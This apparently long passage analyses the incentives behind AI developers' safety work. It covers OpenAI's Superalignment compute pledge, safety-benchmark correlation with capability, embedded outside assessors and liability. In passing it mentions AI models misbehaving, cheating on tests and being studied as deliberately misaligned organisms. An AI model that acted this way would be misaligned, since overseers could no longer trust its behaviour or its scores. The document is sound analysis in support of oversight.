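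The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short from the start. Sutskever's loss of influence could explain only a shortage that began after the vote.

Leike gave similar reasons for leaving. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He thought OpenAI was neglecting security, monitoring, preparedness and societal impact as well as alignment, and he wanted it to put much more effort into preparing for its next models.

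OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike publicly. They wrote that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and that delaying releases for safety was acceptable. According to Kahn, the approach they described emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe.

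Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that moving the researchers into OpenAI's wider research division might help, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people training new models may get their methods used more easily, but they may also be more likely to drift into ordinary product work. Dissolving their team also means that outsiders can no longer count its members.

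### Why nobody could check the pledge

In July 2024 a group of American senators wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI was evaluating its progress on its safety commitments, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the 20 percent promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported.

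This wording is broader than the original. OpenAI had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could fairly deny that it had promised the computing power to one team alone. But it had promised that power for aligning superintelligent systems, and had described the new team's work as additional to its efforts to make current models safer. "Safety efforts" could include evaluations of the next product, so OpenAI could meet the later pledge with visible work that the original didn't cover.

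The amount was unclear too. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. The table shows how many chips the research would get under each reading if a company had 100,000 chips when it made such a pledge and doubled its total every year. The research's share of the company's chips is in brackets.

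| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original chips every year | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (10%) | 20,000 (5%) | 20,000 (2.5%) |
| 5% of the original chips every year | 5,000 (5%) | 5,000 (2.5%) | 5,000 (1.3%) | 5,000 (0.6%) |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 (0.5%) | 1,000 (0.3%) | 17,000 (2.1%) |

The pledge covered only the chips the company owned at the start, so even on the most generous reading, alignment research ends up with a fortieth of the company's chips. On the last reading, nobody could prove a breach before the final year, which for OpenAI ends in July 2027.

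A company is rewarded for a pledge like this on the day it makes the announcement, but keeping the pledge takes years of internal budget decisions. OpenAI also used the 2023 announcement to recruit, and a promise of computing power would appeal to the researchers it wanted to hire. Once they joined, they could see whether the company was keeping its promise.

Until OpenAI changed its policy, the people best placed to reveal a broken pledge risked losing a lot of money by doing so. Kahn reported that the company had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back equity they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. In its letter to the senators, the company promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they bound both sides.

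The Superalignment case is strong evidence that a developer can get credit for a promise long before anyone can check it. It is much weaker evidence of displacement, because Kahn's sources did not say that the missing chips went to visible safety work, and Leike complained that products came before nearly every kind of safety work. The new emphasis on testing looks more like a tilt toward visible work, but Altman and Brockman gave no figures for it, and they may have believed that testing real models teaches researchers more.

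Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by late August, including another cofounder, John Schulman. In early 2026 OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team and moved its seven members elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. That team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so its closure is little evidence about technical alignment research.

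### What developers publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to one category and judged companies' incentives to work on each category. The table gives seven of the 11 categories.

| Category | Papers | Likely effect on reputation | Likely effect on products |
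|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Fewer offensive answers | Much more helpful models |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internal numbers) | 19 | Weak with customers, useful for hiring | Indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures | Models suit riskier uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Supports claims that a model is safe | Some lessons for making models more capable |
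| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Little public attention | Little for now |
| Model organisms (models built with a flaw so that researchers can study it) | 1 | Little, and may backfire | Little |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Weak, because blame is unclear | Valuable as AI agents spread |

The number of papers on a safety topic seems to depend at least as much on how useful the work is to companies as on how much it helps their reputation. The largest category of papers includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more pleasant to use, so a company would pay for it even if nobody cared about safety.

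Evaluations clearly help a company's reputation, but they account for only nine papers. This is weak evidence against a tilt toward visible work, because Delaney and colleagues left out anything companies published in other forms, such as system cards, where companies report many evaluation results.

Interpretability research is harder to explain by either motive. Customers hardly notice it, and its commercial benefits are uncertain. But job-seeking researchers can recognise good work, so it may help a company recruit. Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of these papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason.

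The two categories at the bottom of the table have different problems. If several companies' systems cause an accident together, outsiders can't tell whom to blame, so none of the companies gains much by preventing it. Voters had the same problem with literacy in Mani and Mukand's model. (Google DeepMind had done related work that fell outside the count.) Research on model organisms is easy to publish, but the results can alarm people, encourage new regulation, or later help a court find that the company knew about a danger. A tilt toward work that outsiders reward can therefore reduce effort on some visible work too.

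The count probably misses a good deal of unpublished research. Delaney and colleagues think companies are especially likely to keep robustness research private, because attackers could learn from it. They report only one total for each category over 31 months, so the count can't show whether any category was growing faster than the others.

Later counts cover more papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classified 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, grew from 1,898 papers to 5,286 over that period. The number of safety papers there would have had to almost triple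 to keep the same share, so a rising number doesn't by itself show a shift toward safety.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of resources, because a paper that took three people a month counts the same as one that took twenty people a year and thousands of chips. They therefore can't show how any developer's allocation of staff and computing power has changed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that AI companies track how many researchers they have and how they distribute computing power, and describes both as relatively straightforward. Tracking how researchers spend their time takes somewhat more work. A developer that collected these figures could publish the percentages for evaluations and alignment each year without revealing how many chips it owned.

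### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can also get credit for safety work it hasn't done when it publishes a benchmark score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable in general.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into one capability score, using the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most, which captured about 71 percent of the variation. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means that the two orders are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to rank as less safe. They treated any correlation below 40 percent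 as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering very hard science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting attempts by users to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
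| Avoiding bias when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the four benchmarks at the top of the table track capability at least as closely as those tests track each other. Ren and colleagues estimate that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. They point out that Google DeepMind had reported, as evidence of safety, scores on a version of the bias test with a 76.8 percent correlation with capability.

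This is distortion in Baker's sense, since the measure responds to something other than safety. A developer can raise its score by training a larger model, which it would do anyway to sell a better product. If outsiders don't notice this, the reputational reward meant for safety goes to product development. Alignment researchers' work then has to stand out against improvements that came from extra chips.

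However, a high correlation doesn't make the improvement worthless, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever caused the change. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that scaling alone won't solve. The 2024 evidence suggests that these include flattery and vulnerability to misuse.

Ren and colleagues are less convincing about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. This was a central part of the Superalignment plan. They call the field's evaluations highly liable to misuse because more capable models score higher on GPQA and a reading test. But GPQA was designed to be hard enough for experiments on supervision. An oversight method succeeds if it helps a less knowledgeable judge reach the right answer, and a model's own score doesn't measure that.

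The sample also included only 26 models, so a true correlation of zero or of 60 percent could easily produce a measured one of 33 percent. Measured correlations near the 40 percent cutoff therefore don't reliably show which side of it the true value is on. The models ranged from very small ones to some of the largest that anyone could download in 2024, so capability may explain much less of the difference in safety scores among leading models of similar ability.

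Newer tests, such as Gray Swan's benchmark for cheating, need the same check. A low cheating rate is weaker evidence of alignment work if the model is also much more capable than models that cheat more. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

### Whether evaluations help or hinder alignment research

Evaluations and alignment research use some of the same resources. People who can design a good test for deception could instead be looking for ways to reduce it. Chips are easier to reassign than people, and a company can't buy many more within a quarter, so any chips used for evaluations have to be taken from other work. But most of a developer's chips presumably train and run its products, and if managers take the chips from that work, alignment research will have as many as before.

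Anthropic's response to the break-ins of 2026 probably competed with other work for staff. Two of the investigations the company published were alignment assessments, so alignment researchers presumably did much of the work and couldn't spend that time developing new training methods. This is inferred rather than measured, because Anthropic hasn't said how many people took part or what they would otherwise have done.

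In the same events, testing also helped alignment researchers by giving them detailed records of real misbehaviour, which they would otherwise have had to imagine or provoke. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training after such incidents, as they reported, the faults found in testing also moved effort from capability to safety.

In the theory, these are two separate benefits. A test that shows researchers where a fault is saves them the work of finding it, which makes the tasks complements in cost. A test that alarms managers makes them willing to spend more on alignment, even if the research is as expensive as before.

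The first benefit depends on whether anyone uses the results. Suppose researchers need six weeks to find the cause of a fault by themselves, but only two with a good evaluation, which takes them three weeks to build. Building it saves them a week if they use the results, but they lose three weeks if they never do. A test designed to diagnose a fault is more likely to help than one designed to fill a table in a system card by the release date, although the two may look much the same to outsiders.

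Some evaluations are part of alignment research. The Superalignment team planned to deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods could detect them. If a developer cut all testing to protect alignment research, its researchers could not tell whether their methods worked.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Commercial pressure explains more of this evidence than reputation does. It fits Leike's complaint, the refused requests for chips and the large number of papers on human feedback. Under this explanation, a developer would also neglect any safety work that didn't help its products, whether visible or hidden. Reputation helps explain cases where a company promises more in public than it budgets, as OpenAI seems to have done with its pledge.

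Scientific difficulty probably explains much of the shortage of work on safety by design. One branch, agent foundations, tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to build safer systems on them. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of the branch's main supporters, moved away from it after growing pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The institute doesn't sell AI models, so it can't have moved away to impress customers.

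Researchers may also choose measurable projects to help their own careers, since papers help them find their next job and unpublished failures don't. This is the original career-concerns model, with the researcher as the agent and future employers as the audience. A company that didn't care about its own reputation could still tilt toward publishable work, because it would have to let researchers publish in order to hire them.

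Comparing companies with universities could help separate these explanations. University researchers also need publications, but they have no AI products to sell. If they favoured the same kinds of safety research as company researchers, career incentives would be a more likely cause than the wish to attract customers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* collected papers from both groups, but universities' choices also depend on their grants and their smaller supply of chips, which complicates the comparison.

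Conviction counteracts these incentives. All three companies in Delaney and colleagues' count began partly out of concern about large-scale risks from AI, and some of their staff would do safety work for its own sake, even if it went unrewarded. Delaney and colleagues left this motive out of their analysis because they couldn't tell which kinds of research it would favour, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow.

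In the teacher example, a reward for one task doesn't change how much the teacher likes the other. But a company can lose that kind of motivation when the people who have it leave. The departures from OpenAI in 2024 could have reduced its hidden alignment work even if the rewards for visible work had stayed the same. However, a researcher who leaves one developer may do the same work at another, so the public may lose less than the company does.

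## What the theory recommends, and what survives when the reward is reputation

An employer worried about an unmeasured task can change how it pays people, but Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving competing tasks to different people, restricting what employees may do, and changing who owns the assets they work with. These remedies assume that the employer designs the whole job. Nobody designs an AI developer's reputation, but managers, lawmakers and the organisations that rate developers each control some of the incentives that a developer and its staff face.

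### Weaker rewards inside the company

A market has no direct equivalent of the fixed wage that suits the home contractor, because each customer decides separately what to reward. But a company that promotes people for their papers, or pays them bonuses for publishing, can stop adding these rewards to the one that comes from outside.

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against such rewards when people divide their time between their own projects and teamwork in which nobody can tell who contributed what. An engineer who both writes papers and helps prevent break-ins would have good reason to concentrate on the papers, because papers name their authors, while a year without a break-in is the work of a whole department, plus luck.

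Suppose a researcher earns a reward of 3 from the company for each unit of publishable work, and 2 from future employers who will read the papers. If the company drops its reward, the researcher still earns 2 for each unit. Managers can see some of the work that outsiders miss, so they could offset this with a reward of 2 for each unit of hidden work. But that would correct only the researcher's incentives, and executives may not want to correct those if the company gains from the papers.

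### Separate jobs, shared budget

If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught thinking, a bonus for test scores couldn't draw anyone away from teaching thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom develop this idea in a model with two identical employees and many small tasks. An hour of work is equally tiring on any task, and the employer has a separate noisy measure of each task.

Proposition 5 states that two people should never be jointly responsible for a task. An employee will work on a task only if its reward rate matches the marginal cost of their time, even if they do only half the task. So two people who share a task each need the full rate, and each bears the risk that comes from measuring the task imprecisely.

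For example, suppose two engineers share two 10-hour tasks equally, an extra hour costs each of them 2, and r and σ² are both 1. Each engineer needs a rate of 2 on both tasks. The risk from each task costs each engineer ½ra²σ² = 2, so the total cost of risk is 8. If each engineer takes one whole task instead, both still work 10 hours at a rate of 2, but the total cost of risk falls to 4.

Proposition 6 concerns which tasks to group together. People with heavy workloads need higher rates because an extra hour of work is a greater burden to them, and the cost of risk rises with the square of the rate. Noisy tasks should therefore go to the person with the lighter workload. Suppose one engineer needs a rate of 1 and another needs a rate of 3, and they must divide two equally long tasks whose noise has variances of 1 and 4. If the engineer on the lower rate takes the noisier task, the cost of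 risk is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5. If the other engineer takes it, the cost is 0.5 + 18 = 18.5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best arrangement gives two people different jobs even when they are equally able. One person gets the tasks that are hardest to measure, a lighter workload and weak rewards, while the other gets the easily measured tasks, a heavier workload and strong rewards.

An AI developer could follow this advice by paying its security and long-term alignment teams fixed salaries and rewarding a separate evaluation team for its reports. Security engineers would then spend no time on the reports. But some tasks are hard to separate, as Holmstrom and Milgrom concede. Sealing a test environment is part of running the test, and if a different team is responsible for it, each team may assume the other has done it. That may be one reason Anthropic's security effort in spring 2026 missed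 evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. The model also leaves out complements between tasks, such as what alignment researchers learn from working on evaluations.

Separate teams still depend on executives for staff and chips. Suppose a company has 60 safety engineers, and the value of adding an engineer to a team is inversely proportional to the team's size. Executives who value visible and hidden work equally will assign 30 engineers to each. If reputation makes visible work twice as valuable to the company, they will assign 40 to visible work and 20 to hidden. The company then has both tilt and displacement, even though no engineer has neglected a task. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own leaders and a public promise of computing power, but managers still reportedly turned down its requests for chips.

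### Rules about competing work

Many offices ban personal phone calls, although a few short calls would do no harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting calls to 2 percent of working hours. Their Propositions 3 and 4 show when an employer should ban a side activity that it can't limit.

In the model, an hour in the main job is worth p to the employer and earns the employee a commission of a. If the employer allows a side activity, the employee will do it until another hour of it is worth only a to them. All of that time comes out of the main job, so the employer should allow the activity only if it is worth more in total than the same hours in the main job.

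Suppose an hour in the main job is worth 10, and t hours of the side activity are worth 12t − t². With a commission of 9, the employee spends 1.5 hours on the side activity. Those hours are worth 15.75, compared with 15 in the main job, so the employer should allow it. With a commission of 2, the employee spends 5 hours on it. Those hours are worth 35, compared with 50 in the main job, so the employer should ban it. The first hour of the activity is worth 11, more than an hour in the main job, but the employer has no way to allow only that hour.

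Under Proposition 3, the stronger the reward for the main job, the more freedom the employee should have. Under Proposition 4, noisier measurement lowers the best commission, so employers should impose more bans where they can't measure work well. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this may explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies.

Anthropic's decision in October 2026 to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations was a ban of this kind. Some of those evaluations presumably needed the internet, but the company couldn't yet reliably tell harmless use from harmful use.

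A ban on publishing would do far too much harm, since other developers and lawmakers use what companies publish. A company could instead set a minimum number or share of engineers for hidden work. A minimum of 30 would restore the even split in the 60-engineer example. It would prevent displacement below that number, but not tilt, because the company could hire 100 more people for visible work. A minimum of 50 percent would prevent tilt beyond an even split, but the company could still cut both kinds of work in half. Both minimums are based on staffing rather than results, so executives could meet them by moving their weakest engineers to security or by relabelling product maintenance as hidden work.

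Another option is to make a release conditional on hidden work. Suppose a release would earn a company $200 million, and the security work it ought to do first costs $30 million but saves the company only $20 million in expected losses. The company would do this work only if the release depended on it. It would probably do no more than the condition required, so the wording matters a great deal. The choice of judge also matters, because the $200 million gives executives a reason to be lenient if they judge their own compliance. Several developers have already weakened their promises to pause.

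### Liability as ownership

Proposition 2 deals with a worker who produces output and also looks after an asset, such as a machine or the goodwill of customers. Nobody can measure changes in the asset's value, but its owner gains or loses from them.

If the firm owns the asset, the worker gains nothing by looking after it. Any commission on output would draw all of the worker's attention to output, so the firm should pay a fixed wage. A worker who owned the asset and earned no commission would spend every hour on the asset, so a worker who owns it needs a strong reward for output. Ownership also exposes the worker to bad luck, so it works best when the worker doesn't mind risk much, the asset's value is fairly steady, and the firm can measure output precisely.

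Fast-food chains seemed to fit this pattern when Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10 percent of their sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no incentive pay.

A law that made an AI developer pay for all the harm caused by its models, or by anyone who stole them, would in effect make the developer own the result of its hidden work. If the developer had to pay whether or not it had been careless, no court would need to measure how hard its security team had worked. In the earlier example of four security projects, the developer skipped project C, which cost $10 million a year and was worth $5 million to the developer but $25 million in total. If the developer had to compensate the other victims of a theft, C would be worth the full $25 million to the developer, which would then go ahead with the project.

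Liability works less well for the largest harms. Suppose a disaster would cost the public $500 billion and the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. A project that cut the chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save the public $500 million on average, but the developer only $50 million. If the project cost $100 million, the developer would skip it.

Undetected harm makes this worse. If victims can trace only half of all thefts to the developer, damages have to be twice the harm to give the developer the same incentive, so they reach the limit of what it can pay at half the harm. Insurance would raise that limit, but it would also weaken the incentive unless the insurer could check the hidden work.

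Proposition 2 pairs employees with weak rewards and owners with strong ones. Nobody can weaken the reward from reputation, so AI developers are more like franchisees than managers on a fixed wage. By this reasoning, making developers liable for harm is a better remedy than trying to praise them less, at least for harms they can afford to pay for. Liability might even make praise for visible work more useful, because a developer that worried only about its own liability would have little reason to publish tests that mainly help other companies.

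### When less detail is better

Rating organisations decide how much detail to publish, which affects what companies gain from a better score. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) models a rater that sees a noisy score and commits in advance to a way of reporting it. The market then pays the company what it expects the company's work to be worth.

When there is only one kind of effort, reporting exact scores is best in the standard case, where a higher score is always stronger evidence of effort. If the rater groups several scores into one grade, companies with those scores all earn the average reward, so a company gains less by raising its score.

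The answer can change if the company can also put effort into window dressing, which improves only the score. A simplified example with three possible scores shows why.

| | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the rater publishes every score | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Reward if low and middle scores get the same grade | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

Suppose window dressing raises the chance of a middle score by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of a low score by the same amount, while real work shifts 20 points from a middle score to a high one. If the rater publishes every score, each kind of effort earns 1 on average. If the rater gives low and middle scores the same grade, window dressing earns nothing and real work earns 1.5 on average.

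Saeedi and Shourideh prove a more general result for cases where higher scores are either steadily better or steadily worse evidence of real work rather than window dressing. The best rating then gives a single grade to all scores below some cut-off or to all scores above one. If raising the average score takes less effort through window dressing than through real work, the rater should give one grade to the low scores when window dressing mainly lifts scores, and to the high scores when it mainly spreads them out.

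This doesn't work if real work and window dressing change the distribution of scores in the same way, for example if both just add points. Any grading scheme that discouraged one would then discourage the other too.

A rater of AI models would therefore need to know how companies game its tests. Coaching a model on familiar kinds of question might turn a poor score into a middling one, or it might produce suspiciously excellent scores, and the two cases call for opposite rating schemes. The rater would also have to keep the detailed scores private, but a developer with a middling score would want to announce it to avoid being confused with the worst. In the theoretical model, information matters only for its effect on the company's effort, whereas a customer choosing between a low-scoring AI model and a middling one would want the detailed scores.

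### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Testing the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, for example. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company, so at least a few outsiders can now see some of the hidden work.

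Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR had less freedom in its earlier review of part of the company's August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the report itself to go on, and Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review, but did neither.

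OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares to contract work. Apollo Research described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

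| | Access | Publication | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | METR publishes its results, with no company veto | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use | Two public reports | To publish what employees say, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
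| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | One public report, under Transluce's editorial control | No publication of results on internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't keep this promise, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships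 with the assessors.

Apollo's terms give OpenAI some control over what the public learns from the people who do the hidden work. But Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so a refusal can also make the company look bad. Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can give staff credit for work the public never hears about.

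If a six-week visit starts on a known date, OpenAI could improve its behavior temporarily, as nursing homes did for inspectors. Transluce has some protection against this because it can read transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI can't change how it behaved in those.

The first major report from inside Anthropic was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence it couldn't discuss.

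Assessors can also compare a company's public statements with its private writing. A company that expects this check gains less from careful wording. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In an unpublished version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

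### The work that stays unmeasured

OpenAI's four assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not the protection of model weights from theft. If the assessments succeed, they could weaken the company's incentive to work on security.

Adding a third task to the reputation model shows how. Suppose outsiders can judge work on evaluations with a precision of 1, and work on alignment and security with a precision of 0.25 each. Their earlier belief about the company has a precision of 1, the stakes are 9, and no task makes another harder or easier. Now suppose assessors raise the precision for alignment to 1.

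| | Evaluations | Alignment | Security | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assessors | 3.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.40 |
| With assessors for alignment | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0.69 | 6.23 |

Alignment work triples and total effort rises, but security work falls by 23 percent. As in the two-task model, the more precise signal gets more weight and the vaguer one gets less. Security work would fall further if it competed with alignment for staff. The public may still benefit overall. If evaluations and alignment are equally valuable, the public loses only if a unit of security work is worth more than about five times a unit of either.

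In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, an employer would face a similar problem. The better an employer can measure one task, the more it can safely reward competing tasks. An employer that found a good measure of alignment work might therefore increase the rewards for both alignment and evaluations. Security would then lose staff to both if the employer still couldn't measure security work.

If assessors also raised the precision for security to 1, the company would put 2.25 units into each task, and total effort would rise to 6.75. Security is the hardest of the three to report on in detail, but METR has already published conclusions without publishing most of the evidence behind them, and a security assessor could do the same.
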